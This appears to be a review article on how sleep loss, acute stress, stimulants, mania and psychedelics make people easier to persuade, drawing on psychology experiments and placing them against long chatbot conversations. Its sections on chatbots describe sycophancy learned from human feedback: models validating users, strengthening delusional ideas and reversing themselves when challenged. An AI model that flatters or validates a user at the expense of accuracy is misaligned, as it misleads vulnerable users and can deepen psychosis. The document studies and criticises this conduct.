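# User states that make people unusually vulnerable to persuasion by AI systems

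## What it means for a person's state to make them easier to persuade

How easily a person is persuaded depends on their current state as well as their lasting traits. Someone who has not slept for two nights, or who took a psychedelic last weekend, may weigh an argument differently than they would in an ordinary week. Research on such effects comes from several fields, including the study of police interviews, attitude change and psychotic illness. This research is newly relevant because a great many people now hold long conversations with AI chatbots. Experiments have measured how far AI systems can move the opinions of ordinary volunteers. None appears to have first put people into a state such as sleep deprivation and then had an AI system try to persuade them, so the evidence about the danger is indirect.

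Five conditions matter most. Sleep loss means going at least one night without sleep, or sleeping too little for several nights in a row. Acute stress is the short-lived reaction to a threat or a hard demand, in which the heart speeds up and the body releases adrenaline and cortisol. Stimulants such as amphetamine, methylphenidate and cocaine raise alertness and the activity of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Some people take stimulants on prescription, often for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and others take them without one. Mania is an episode of abnormally raised or irritable mood and unusually high energy, typically with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and grandiose ideas. It occurs mainly in bipolar disorder. Recent exposure to psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD includes the hours of intoxication and the days or weeks afterwards, when, according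 to one theory, beliefs remain easier to change than usual.

These conditions overlap a good deal. Mania cuts sleep, stimulants keep people awake, and a crisis at work can bring stress and insomnia together.

Clinicians worry most about psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that usually involves delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. AI-associated psychosis is psychosis that begins or worsens during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, treat it as a provisional concept and point out that an existing illness could just as plausibly cause the heavy use. They advise clinicians to ask whether a patient's chatbot use clusters around periods of insomnia, intoxication or acute stress.

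### States and traits

A state is a temporary condition, lasting hours to weeks, while a trait is a long-term feature such as age, intelligence or personality. Much of the research on suggestibility concerns traits. For example, *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* (Biondi, Mazza and colleagues, 2020) tested 172 people in Italy aged 55 and over and found that those aged 75 or more were the most suggestible.

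Findings about a trait do not automatically apply to the state that resembles it. Polczyk, Kuczek and colleagues (2024), in *Interrogative Suggestibility Revisited*, list a few studies in which more anxious people were more suggestible and a larger number in which they were not. These findings are only loosely relevant to acute stress, because an anxious person may be calm during a test and a usually calm person may be terrified on the day of a car crash. Briñol and Petty, in *Individual Differences in Attitude Change*, note that motives such as the wish to understand or the wish for approval can be chronic or temporary, and that they vary within one person across situations.

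Evidence that a state makes people easier to persuade has to separate the effect of the state from other differences between people. Comparing bad sleepers with good sleepers mixes the effect of lost sleep with the effects of age, illness, money worries and anything else that differs between the groups. To isolate the state, researchers have to assign people to it at random or compare the same people in and out of it. Random assignment is feasible for sleep loss, stress and single doses of some drugs, but not for mania. People who seek out psychedelics probably differ from people who avoid them even before taking any, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the drug's effect.

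### Persuasion, suggestibility, compliance and belief plasticity

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them, deliberately or not. Many definitions require intent, which is hard to attribute to software. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement and counts an AI system's output as persuasive if it reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their beliefs, preferences or behaviour. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. It acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a fitness coach may cite good medical evidence while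 also shaming the client. A person's state makes the distinction harder still, because a paragraph that persuades a rested reader with good reasons may persuade an exhausted one mainly through its confident tone.

Suggestibility is readiness to accept a suggestion without adequate grounds for it. Biondi and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist William McDougall, who in 1919 wrote of people accepting a proposition with conviction "in the absence of logically adequate grounds". Compliance means outwardly going along with a request or claim without believing it, as when someone nods at a salesman to get rid of him. Belief plasticity is how far a person's beliefs move in response to a given piece of information or argument. High plasticity can be a virtue, as when someone revises a view sharply on hearing good evidence, and such a person may have very low suggestibility.

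Laboratory tests often combine these. One example is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which psychologists developed with police interviews in mind. The participant listens to a short story, recalls it, waits 50 minutes, recalls it again and then answers 20 questions, 15 of which contain a misleading cue. One question is whether the woman's glasses broke in the struggle, although the story mentions no glasses. The Yield score is the number of suggestions the participant accepts. The interviewer then firmly tells the participant that they made a number of errors and asks all 20 questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers the participant changes.

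Polczyk and colleagues gave the scale to 195 adults. People who took the standard version without any warning accepted about 5 of the 15 suggestions on average. Afterwards the experimenters explained the real purpose of the test and went through the questions again, asking participants whether each suggested detail had been in the story. Across the whole group, people had accepted the suggestion in 78% of the cases where they wrongly thought the detail came from the story, 29% of the cases where they did not know, and 10% of the cases where they knew the story did not contain it. Two people may therefore get the same Yield score of 5 for different reasons, one because they misremembered the story and the other because they went along with the questioner.

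Among people who took the standard version, a warning that some questions might mislead cut acceptance from 21% to 9% when they knew the detail was absent. It made no reliable difference when they believed they had heard the detail. A warning doesn't help someone who can't tell which question is false. Even the 10% may include participants who distrusted their own memory and sincerely took the question to be right, rather than just complying.

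Belief plasticity has little effect on such a score. No participant held an opinion about the woman's glasses before the session, so none had a belief to give up. A state that impairs memory could raise Yield considerably in a person who would not change their mind about politics, medicine or their own importance. The name of the test is therefore a poor guide to what increased in experiments on sleep loss or stress.

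Other experiments separate outward agreement from belief more clearly. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. In one of them, participants followed the group on 43% of the trials where the actors were wrong when they answered in public, and on 12.5% when they answered in private. Without group pressure, the error rate was 1%. Most of the conformity was compliance, meaning outward agreement without belief, and a smaller part looks like real acceptance. Sowden and colleagues then tested 21 women, each in a group with three actors. The participants judged shades of grey and either spoke or typed their answers, and the same people showed both compliance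 and acceptance.

A conversation with a chatbot resembles the private condition more than the public one, because nobody else is watching and disagreeing with software has no social consequences. Compliance may therefore explain less of any shift in what people say, and changes in belief may explain more. However, people who treat a chatbot as a friend could well feel some pressure to agree with it.

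### What separates a chatbot from a human persuader

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training can produce it. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text. They then ask people to score samples of its answers and adjust the model towards the kind of answer that scores well, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People prefer information that supports what they already think, and they reason their way towards comforting conclusions, so raters tend to favour answers that validate their views, and the model learns to validate. This happens because training optimises for the score, which is an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted, including accuracy and the user's long-term good.

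Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular leading AI models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful scenarios.

Chatbots are unusual in more than their agreement with users. They are available at four in the morning, when friends are asleep, and they adapt the content and style of their replies to whatever the user has revealed. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that back-and-forth exchange lets an AI system change its strategy in real time in response to the user's input, and that long conversations let it persuade in steps too small to notice. They add that nobody reviews most of these conversations because there are so many. A human persuader would get tired, bored or worried over nine hours, and might end the conversation for any of these reasons.

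Dohnány and colleagues also point out that when people talk to each other, a speaker's expressed confidence helps the listener judge how far to believe them, whereas chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not the content is accurate. Chatbots also tend to reverse themselves too readily when challenged. A user who dislikes an answer can give new instructions or start a new conversation, which they couldn't do with a doctor or a sister.

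Persuaders usually draw listeners towards a position the persuader already holds, whereas a sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever idea the user brings. It repeats the idea with supporting detail, which sounds to the user like a second opinion. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the strengthened belief goes back into the conversation and shapes the next reply. The word "reinforce" in the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues therefore matters here, because the main danger for a manic or sleepless user may be that the chatbot gives their own idea more authority.

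### Taking a message in and accepting it

A model from the late 1960s by the psychologist William McGuire gives a reason to doubt that people always become easier to persuade as their condition worsens. As Chaiken (1980) summarises it, features of the source, the message and the audience affect opinions by influencing either reception (attention and comprehension) or yielding (accepting what was received). Both steps have to succeed, so the chance of attitude change is the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of yielding to it once received.

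Many conditions push the two factors, reception and yielding, in opposite directions. A tired person follows an argument less well, but may also find fewer objections to the parts they do follow. As an invented example, suppose a rested person has a 0.8 chance of taking in a message and a 0.2 chance of then accepting it, which gives a 0.16 chance of persuasion. If tiredness changes those chances to 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of persuasion rises to 0.20. If exhaustion changes them to 0.2 and 0.5, it falls to 0.10. The exhausted person is then the least likely of the three to be persuaded, even though they are the most likely to accept a message they have taken in.

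The low figure for exhaustion depends on the message arriving once. A lecture or an advertisement that the listener fails to follow is gone. A chatbot can rephrase, shorten, give an example and try again, as often as the user asks. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, the invented figures would develop like this:

| Condition | One explanation | Three explanations | Explanation until understood |
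|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Tired | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Exhausted | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

By the third attempt, the exhausted person is more likely than the rested one to have been persuaded. If the explainer keeps trying indefinitely, only the chance of yielding to an argument once it is understood matters. Poor comprehension gives some protection against persuasion, and the patience that makes chatbots good tutors may remove it. But treating each attempt as independent overstates how much repetition helps, since a person who cannot concentrate at all may miss the fifth version as they missed the first, or may close the laptop.

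McGuire's model also leaves out persuasion that works without comprehension. Briñol and Petty describe a range from careful thought about a message to hardly any. People who want to be accurate but cannot process the information, because of noise or distraction, for instance, look for simple cues to accuracy such as the source's credibility. An exhausted user who can no longer follow an answer may still notice that it was long, fluent and confident in tone. On this account, a state may change what persuades someone more than how much they can be persuaded. Strong arguments lose some of their advantage over weak ones, and the speaker's apparent authority matters more. Briñol and Petty also hold that attitudes are stronger when they come from effortful thinking, so a view that someone picks up from a cue after a sleepless night may not last.

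### How much weight a belief and a message carry

McGuire's model treats attitude change as something that happens or does not. A second approach, common in computational psychiatry, asks how far a belief moves and how firm it is afterwards. It starts from the prior, meaning what a person believed before new information arrived together with how firmly they believed it. Each belief and each piece of evidence has a precision, the confidence that the person gives it. Manjaly and Iglesias (2020), in *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy*, define precision as the inverse of variance and describe the updated belief as a compromise between prior and evidence, with their relative precision setting the terms. For a belief and a message on a single scale, the rule is:

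new belief = prior + (message precision ÷ total precision) × (message − prior)

Total precision, the sum of the two precisions, is also the precision of the new belief. This follows from the standard formulas for combining two bell-shaped distributions, which *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* sets out.

Suppose a man puts the chance that his invention will make him famous at 20 out of 100, with a precision of 4. A chatbot conveys that the chance is 80, and he gives that message a precision of 1. The message carries one fifth of the total weight, so he moves one fifth of the 60-point gap, or 12 points, to 32. (If a precision of 1 stands for a margin of error of 10 points, a precision of 4 stands for 5 points.) These figures, like those for tiredness, are illustrative.

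A change in his state could loosen his hold on what he believed before, lowering the precision of his prior from 4 to 1. The prior and the message would then count equally, and he would end at 50. He would also end at 50 if his prior kept its precision of 4 but the message seemed like a revelation to him, giving it a precision of 4 as well. A questionnaire that recorded only his new estimate would show the same shift in both cases.

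The two beliefs differ in firmness. Total precision is 2 after the loosened prior and 8 after the message that felt like a revelation. If a sceptical friend argues for 20 the next day, with a precision of 2, the man with the loosened prior goes back to 35, while the man with the revelation goes back only to 44. A loosened prior describes a pliable mind, which moves towards whatever it hears next, including corrections. An overweighted message is closer to a delusion that forms quickly and then resists correction. An experiment can distinguish the two only if it follows the first message with another in the opposite direction, or asks people how sure they are.

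Psychiatrists use the same arithmetic to explain psychosis. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) attributes both hallucinations and delusions to errors in how precision is set. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reviews the standard version of that view, in which priors are too imprecise, incoming evidence is too precise, or both. Consistent with this, people with psychosis are less prone to some visual illusions that depend on prior expectations. But the review also reports conflicting findings, especially for hallucinations, where several experiments indicate that priors are too strong. A related theory holds that excess dopamine makes unimportant events seem significant.

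Timing may account for some of the conflict. *A continuum hypothesis of psychotomimetic rapid antidepressants* describes a proposal in which expectations in early perception weaken, perhaps most at the start of an illness, while higher-level beliefs later harden and dominate what the person perceives. If that is right, a person could go from being easily influenced to holding a fixed delusion within one episode, and advice suited to the early stage would fail later. However, most of the evidence concerns perception. Sterzer and colleagues stress that precision may go wrong at one level of the brain's processing and not at another, so a weak response to a visual illusion doesn't prove that someone will believe what a chatbot tells them about their destiny.

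By the same arithmetic, some states could leave people no easier to persuade, or even make them harder to persuade. Tiredness might equally weaken the man's memory of why he was sceptical and his grasp of the chatbot's case. If both precisions halve, to 2 and 0.5, he still ends up at 32, as he did when rested, but he is less sure of it. If tiredness weakens his grasp of the message more than it weakens his prior, he moves less than he would have when rested.

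Sycophancy works differently, because a message that agrees with the listener makes him more certain of his belief without changing it. Suppose the man with the loosened prior, at 50 with a precision of 2, tells the chatbot that he now thinks fame is as likely as not. Six replies that endorse this estimate, each with a precision of 1, leave him at 50 but raise his total precision to 8. He is then as hard to persuade as the man who had the revelation, and the sceptical friend can bring him back only to 44. This calculation assumes that he counts each reply as independent evidence. If he realised that the chatbot was repeating his own view, he ought to give the replies no weight.

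## Laboratory experiments on sleep loss and acute stress

Experimenters can randomly assign people to sleep loss or acute stress, by keeping volunteers awake overnight or telling them they must soon give a speech. Most of the experiments measured outcomes close to persuasion, such as signing a false statement, picking up a misleading detail or moving an estimate towards somebody else's, rather than persuasion itself. A night without sleep increased several of these. The findings on stress are more mixed, and in both fields some experiments found people no easier to sway, or less responsive to new information.

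### Signing a false confession

The most striking result comes from research on police interrogation. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, brought 88 students at Michigan State University to a laboratory three times. At every visit the students saw an on-screen warning never to press the Escape key, because this could destroy the study's data. The key is in a corner of the keyboard, where an accidental press is unlikely, and a researcher watched them work. About a week after the first visit, the students returned for a night. Half slept for eight hours in laboratory bedrooms and half stayed awake under supervision. They had picked their dates without knowing whether they would be allowed to sleep, and found out at about 11 p.m. that night.

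In the morning each student read a personal statement about their time in the laboratory, which falsely alleged that they had pressed the Escape key during their first visit. The researchers asked them to tick a box confirming that the statement was accurate and to type their name. Of the 44 rested students, 8 (18%) signed. Of the 44 who had been awake all night, 22 (50%) signed. Those who refused saw the statement again and were asked a second time, which brought the totals to 39% of the rested students and 68% of the sleep-deprived students.

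Frenda and colleagues estimated that the odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high after a sleepless night (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.8). Odds are the ratio of signers to refusers, which was 22 to 22 among the sleepless students and 8 to 36 among the rested students. In terms of probability, the sleepless students were about 2.8 times as likely to sign. After the second request, 8 more sleepless students and 9 more rested students signed, so the whole difference between the groups had appeared at the first request.

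The study doesn't show how many of the signers believed the statement, because the researchers asked only the refusers which parts they thought were wrong. The students who had been up for about a day had good reason to sign without believing it, since they were tired, the request came at the end of the session, and the consequences of signing were unclear. But the allegation concerned a single keystroke a week earlier, and a student might honestly have doubted their own memory of it.

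Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, consider both explanations plausible. An exhausted suspect may confess just to stop the questioning. But lost sleep also impairs working memory and attention, which could leave a person confused enough to believe they are guilty, especially if the interrogator claims to have evidence. The difference matters for chatbots because a user can end a conversation by closing the window. If the students signed so they could go to bed, the result is weak evidence of what a tired user would come to believe.

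Carelessness does not explain the result, since all but two students passed a check on whether they were reading and understanding the materials, and excluding those two did not change it. Mood did not explain it either, since signers and refusers reported similar feelings. At the first visit, the students had answered three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks the price of a ball if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball (the answer is five cents, though most people think of ten). Lost sleep had a much larger effect on signing among students who gave the tempting answers. Students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale also had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whichever group they were in.

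Frenda and colleagues suggest that lost sleep impairs people's ability to foresee consequences, hold back impulses and resist suggestion. *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* (2025) proposes, more specifically, that interrogation drains a finite pool of self-control. The evidence for such a pool is weak. In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) had 23 laboratories test whether one effortful task reduces self-control in the next, and the average effect was close to zero. Sleep loss could still weaken self-control even if no such pool exists.

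Krizan and Curran cite a second experiment, by Scherr and colleagues, alongside the Escape-key study. They report that sleep-deprived people were five times more likely to sign for both minor and moderate offences, though this figure is probably also an odds ratio. They still call the experimental evidence preliminary.

### Misleading details and false memories

Research on sleep loss and leading questions goes back to a 1996 study by Mark Blagrove, which Frenda, Patihis and colleagues describe in *Sleep Deprivation and False Memories of Event Details* as the only experiment with realistic material before their own. Sleep-deprived participants yielded to leading questions about a story more often than rested ones. However, Blagrove tested the two groups at different times of day, and time of day also affects alertness. It is also unclear whether the sleep-deprived participants misremembered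 the story or just agreed with the questioner, a problem that affects the Gudjonsson scale too.

Frenda and colleagues tried to distinguish false memories from mere agreement with a misleading text. They showed 104 students two series of 50 photographs, one of a man breaking into a car and one of a thief stealing a woman's wallet. Later the students read a written account of each series, which contradicted the photographs on three points. A test then asked them about the details and where they had got each answer. An answer counted as a false memory only if the student gave the wrong detail from the text and claimed to have seen it in the photographs.

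The experiment varied when the students saw the photographs. Some saw them in the morning, after a night with or without sleep. Among these students, those who had not slept had more false memories than those who had. The difference was 0.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is conventionally considered medium. Other students saw the photographs the evening before, while still rested, then read the misleading text and took the test after that night. Among them, losing sleep made no reliable difference to false memories.

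This is probably because a sleepless person forms poor memories of what they see, and a later account fills the gaps. If so, someone who has been awake for two nights is easier to mislead about those two nights than about things they knew beforehand. That would include the conversation itself, since a user who has been typing until dawn may not remember how tentatively they first suggested an idea. But the result is fragile, because each of the four groups had only about 26 students and the difference between the two arrangements was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

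*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong et al., 2016) used the same procedure in Singapore, with 24 false details instead of six. It compared 18 young adults who had stayed awake all night, 20 who had spent five hours a night in bed for a week, and 20 controls who had spent eight. The people who had stayed awake chose the misleading answers considerably more often than the controls (d = 0.99). The week of short nights had about half that effect (d = 0.53), which was not statistically significant in a group of that size. In a second experiment with 54 adolescents, a week of five-hour nights had a similar effect (d = 0.58), which just reached significance.

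Lo and colleagues found no significant difference in either age group on the stricter measure, which requires people to claim that they saw the false detail in the photographs. The American experiment had the reverse pattern, with a significant difference on the strict measure and only a trend on the looser one. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that sleep loss makes people more prone to include misleading details in their answers, but they don't establish how often people then believe that they witnessed those details. Lo and colleagues also think that the cause is poor storage of the original event, but their sleep-deprived groups had all lost sleep before they saw the photographs, so the experiments could not test when the sleep loss matters.

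Another part of the American research suggests that some of these errors disappear under questioning. Frenda and colleagues gave 193 students in California a questionnaire that falsely claimed many people had seen video footage of the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania on 11 September 2001, and asked whether they had seen it too. No such footage exists. Of the 28 students who had slept five hours or less the night before, 54% said they had seen it, compared with 33% of the others. When an interviewer asked them again later in the session, the figures fell to 21% and 20%, even though the interviewer repeated the false claim. The students chose their own bedtimes, so other differences between the groups could explain the initial gap.

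Outside the laboratory the effects look smaller. For *False Memories in the Field*, Kloft, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) recruited 279 visitors at Lowlands, a Dutch music festival, who had slept 5.9 hours on average the night before, compared with 7.5 on a usual night. Each put on a virtual-reality headset, walked around a bar and saw a fight break out. An interviewer then asked about the scene, and five of the questions offered two wrong answers, for example whether the backpack on the chair was blue or green, when there was no backpack. People who had slept less picked one of the offered answers more often, on about 0.18 more of the five questions for each hour less sleep. Hours of sleep accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. People who had slept less also said yes more often to neutral questions about things that were not in the bar, such as Christmas decorations.

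Sleep was unrelated to whether people accepted false details in leading questions such as "The attacker had a black coat on, right?". The interviewer also claimed to have seen each visitor at a festival event that never happened, either a surprise concert or a free beer tent. About 13% came to believe this at least slightly, and 6% reported some memory of it, but short sleepers were no more likely to do either. Kloft and colleagues advise caution about this null result because so few people believed the story. It is also hard for a suggestion to overwrite a person's memory of the same weekend. Even so, the pattern looks more like going along with an awkward question than forming a new belief.

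### Taking advice after a night without sleep

The sleep experiment closest to a chatbot conversation is *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), which randomly assigned 96 students in Germany to a normal night's sleep or 24 hours without sleep. The next morning, in separate cubicles, the students estimated the flight distance between pairs of European cities. After each estimate, the screen showed a figure from one of two advisers, and the student gave a final answer. The researchers described the advisers as earlier participants who had ranked 7th and 52nd out of 100 for accuracy. The good adviser's figures were wrong by 16% on average and the mediocre adviser's by 55%.

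The researchers measured how far each student moved with a standard formula:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone guesses that Paris is 400 km from Amsterdam, is then advised that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. They have moved 50 of a possible 100 km, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The same fraction determines how far a belief moves in the precision-weighting rule. Over all the trials, rested students gave advice a weight of 0.34 and sleepless students gave it 0.43. The rested students therefore gave their own guess about twice as much weight as the advice, and the sleepless students about 1.3 times as much.

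| | Rested | Sleepless |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the mediocre adviser | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Weight given to the good adviser | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Average error of first estimates | 46% | 52% |
| Drop in error after mediocre advice (percentage points) | 8 | 5 |
| Drop in error after good advice (percentage points) | 20 | 27 |

The sleep-deprived students gave extra weight mainly to the mediocre adviser (d = 0.78). The increase for the good adviser was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.32). Students could see which adviser each piece of advice came from, so the sleep-deprived ones had not simply lost track of who was reliable. Häusser and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen to rely on others because they felt less confident. That would be reasonable, since their own first estimates were now about as inaccurate as the mediocre adviser's.

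Yielding more to the good adviser also helped the sleepless students, who gained more from good advice than the rested students did. They started with somewhat worse estimates, though the difference was not statistically significant, and finished with an average error of 23%, against 24% for the rested group, so good advice had made up for the lost night of sleep. A tired doctor or driver who consults an accurate chatbot may be better off for trusting it more. Whether a tired person's readiness to accept advice does harm depends mostly on the quality of the advice.

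The formula ignores direction, so a student who starts at 400, sees advice of 500 and moves away to 350 also scores 0.5. If sleepless people change their answers more erratically, their scores will partly reflect noise rather than trust in the adviser. Noise cannot explain the larger accuracy gains from good advice, because random changes would not have brought people closer to the truth, but it could explain part of the rise in scores with the mediocre adviser, where the extra movement did not make answers more accurate.

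This experiment is more relevant to AI systems than the confession study in one respect. The advice came as text on a screen from someone who was not there, so the students had little social reason to please the adviser. Häusser and colleagues expected a bigger effect from advisers who were present or more directive, and a chatbot can be directive. But a chatbot also gives reasons, which these advisers did not, and the experiment used questions in which few people have a personal stake, such as the distance from Dublin to Helsinki.

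### Experiments in which tired people use evidence less

Other experiments give people evidence instead of advice, and lost sleep tends to reduce the influence of that evidence. In the Bayes Decisions Task, participants learn the starting odds of an event, then see a sample of new evidence and have to combine the two. Lim, Bennett and Drummond (2025), in *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating*, write that in several earlier experiments of this kind, including their own, restricted sleep made people rely less on the new evidence and more on the starting odds. One of these, *Voluntary Sleep Choice and Its Effects on Bayesian Decisions* (Dickinson, Drummond and Dyche, 2016), compared students who chose to sleep less than six hours a night with students who slept more than seven.

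Lim, Boardman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, reported in *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information sources in probabilistic decision-making*. In one, several short nights made people rely less on both the starting odds and the new evidence, while a whole night without sleep made no significant difference. In the other, short nights made people rely less on new evidence, especially in the morning. The researchers did not find that people became less accurate in either experiment. If confidence in both sources falls together, people may change their beliefs as much as they would when rested, but hold the new beliefs less firmly.

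The participants in these experiments did not fully use information that takes effort to combine. The results do not show that tired people cling to their convictions, because the "prior" in the task is a set of odds that the experimenter has just supplied, not a belief the participants already held. The effort involved may reconcile these results with the advice experiment, since a tired person can simply copy an adviser's estimate but has to work to use a sample of evidence. Krizan and Curran cite research in which sleep-deprived people preferred less demanding activities and easier strategies. If that is the reason, lost sleep would make people more responsive to conclusions, which chatbots usually supply, and less responsive to the evidence behind them. An experiment could test this by offering the same information both as an estimate and as a sample of evidence.

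Lim and colleagues then studied how people learn from feedback over time. Thirty-six healthy adults spent one week with nine hours a night in bed and another with five, in random order. After each week they played a game with two islands. One island paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and on every turn there was a 10% chance that the two would swap without warning. The model that best described the players' choices updates the value of an island after every visit:

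new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The model counts a reward as 1 and no reward as 0, and it has separate learning rates for rewards and disappointments. A rested player's learning rate for rewards was about 0.86, so a single payout raised an island's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.93. A week of short nights pushed this rate close to the maximum of 1, so the estimate after a win depended almost entirely on that win and very little on the island's earlier results. The learning rate for disappointments did not clearly change. Choices also became more random. Players still picked the better island as often as before, so the change appeared only in the model's estimates.

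Other sleep experiments found somewhat different effects. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Gerhardsson and colleagues in which two nights of four hours' sleep made people less sensitive to negative feedback but did not change their response to rewards. They point out that both results shift the balance towards positive feedback. Studies of people kept awake for 30 or 62 hours found that feedback had less effect on them overall and that they adapted poorly when the rules changed. A shift towards rewards would be worrying in people using an AI system that praises them, since they would respond to approval but not to correction. However, winning a few points in a task about an imaginary island is very different from being told that one's theory is brilliant.

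*The Relationship Between Sleep Loss and Decision Making* (Lim, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes some of this work, also reports that people on restricted sleep were less likely to seek additional information, even when it might have improved their judgement. A tired user may therefore be less likely to check a chatbot's claim elsewhere, whether or not they found it convincing.

Sleep loss also affects what people tell others. According to Krizan and Curran, research on personal memories, some of it Krizan's own, suggests that sleep-deprived people recall less about their past, with fewer details of time and place. They add that fatigue may make it harder to search for memories. A tired person can therefore be less forthcoming in an interview but more willing to sign what the interviewer has written.

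It is unclear whether people notice that their judgement has changed. Häusser and colleagues cite two studies in which sleep-deprived people's confidence fell in line with their performance. Krizan and Curran cite others in which how sleepy people felt only partly matched how well they performed, so they had limited insight into their impairment. In the experiments on suggestion, sleepiness strongly predicted who signed the false confession but was unrelated to false memories of the photographs.

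### Stress and misinformation

Acute stress and tiredness affect people somewhat differently. Krizan and Curran note that stress during a crime helps people remember central details, such as a weapon pointed at them, but makes them worse at remembering peripheral ones.

Two experiments suggest that stress can protect people from misinformation. In *Stress reduces the incorporation of misinformation into an established memory*, Schmidt, Rosga and colleagues (2014) put volunteers under stress shortly before giving them false information about an event they had experienced the day before. The stressed volunteers incorporated less of it into their memories than the unstressed ones did. In *Encoding negative events under stress*, Hoscheidt, LaBar and colleagues (2014) applied the stress earlier, just before participants watched an upsetting slideshow, and gave some of them false details about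 it two days later. Stressed participants who had found the slideshow highly arousing were less likely to accept false details about its most upsetting part.

People under severe stress still make serious errors. In *Misinformation can influence memory for recently experienced, highly stressful events*, Morgan, Southwick and colleagues (2013) tested more than 800 military personnel who had gone through a mock prisoner-of-war camp. In some conditions, more than half of those who saw a misleading photograph later identified the wrong person as their interrogator. All of the participants had been through the camp, so the study does not show whether the stress made them easier to mislead.

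### Threat and the uptake of bad news

*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón et al., 2018) provides the clearest evidence that stress changes beliefs about the future. Participants estimated their risk of misfortunes such as burglary or serious illness, learned how common each one is, and then estimated their risk again. In earlier research with this task, people revised their estimates more when the true figure was lower than their estimate than when it was higher. For example, someone who estimated a 40% risk of burglary and learned that the average was 30% would lower their estimate by more than someone who started at 20% would raise theirs.

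In the laboratory, the researchers led some participants to expect a stressful public speech. People usually take in good news more readily than bad, but this group did not, because they took in bad news better than the other participants did. The researchers found a similar pattern in firefighters on duty, whose anxiety varied naturally from person to person. The firefighters' result is a correlation, and both samples were small, but it is encouraging that the experiment and the workplace study agree.

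Taking in bad news more readily is different from being gullible. The information in the experiment was accurate, and the threatened participants lost a bias by responding more evenly to good and bad news. Generally gullible people would also have moved further towards good news. But the experiment included no false warnings, so it doesn't show whether people under threat can tell a sound warning from an unsound one. A chatbot could give an unsound warning, for example by agreeing that a parked van is suspicious when a user is afraid that their neighbours are watching them.

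*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argues that the apparent preference for good news in this task can arise from the way researchers score the answers, even if people respond to both kinds of news rationally. That would undermine the claim that calm people are biased. It would cast less doubt on the difference between threatened and calm participants, since both groups did the same task, although a misleading gap could still appear if the groups started from different estimates.

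Stress does not necessarily make learning worse, either. In *Acute stress alters probabilistic reversal learning in healthy male adults* (2023), Wieland, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 28 men a task similar to the island game, once after public speaking and mental arithmetic in front of judges and once after a calm session. The men chose correctly slightly more often when stressed.

### Anxiety, excitement and doubtful offers

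Anxiety seems to make people take more advice, much as lost sleep does. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports experiments in which people made anxious by something unrelated to the task had less confidence in their own judgement, sought more advice and relied on it more. They were also poor at telling good advice from bad, and advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. If the finding holds, it would be the most direct evidence that a stressful state makes people less selective about whom they trust. It needs replication by an independent team, however, because Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies.

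Other emotions have different effects. Häusser and colleagues cite earlier work, also by Gino, in which people who felt grateful for an unrelated reason took more advice and people who felt angry took less. A stressed user who is mainly angry could therefore be harder to advise than a calm one.

Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) studied something closer to commercial persuasion in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*. They randomly assigned adults aged 30 to 40 and 65 to 85 to a task that produced excitement, one that produced unpleasant arousal such as anger, or a calmer one. The participants then looked at misleading advertisements and said how willing they were to buy the products. Both kinds of arousal increased their willingness to buy, by a similar amount in the two age groups. If excitement increases susceptibility as much as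 unpleasant arousal does, the intensity of an emotion may matter more than whether it is pleasant.

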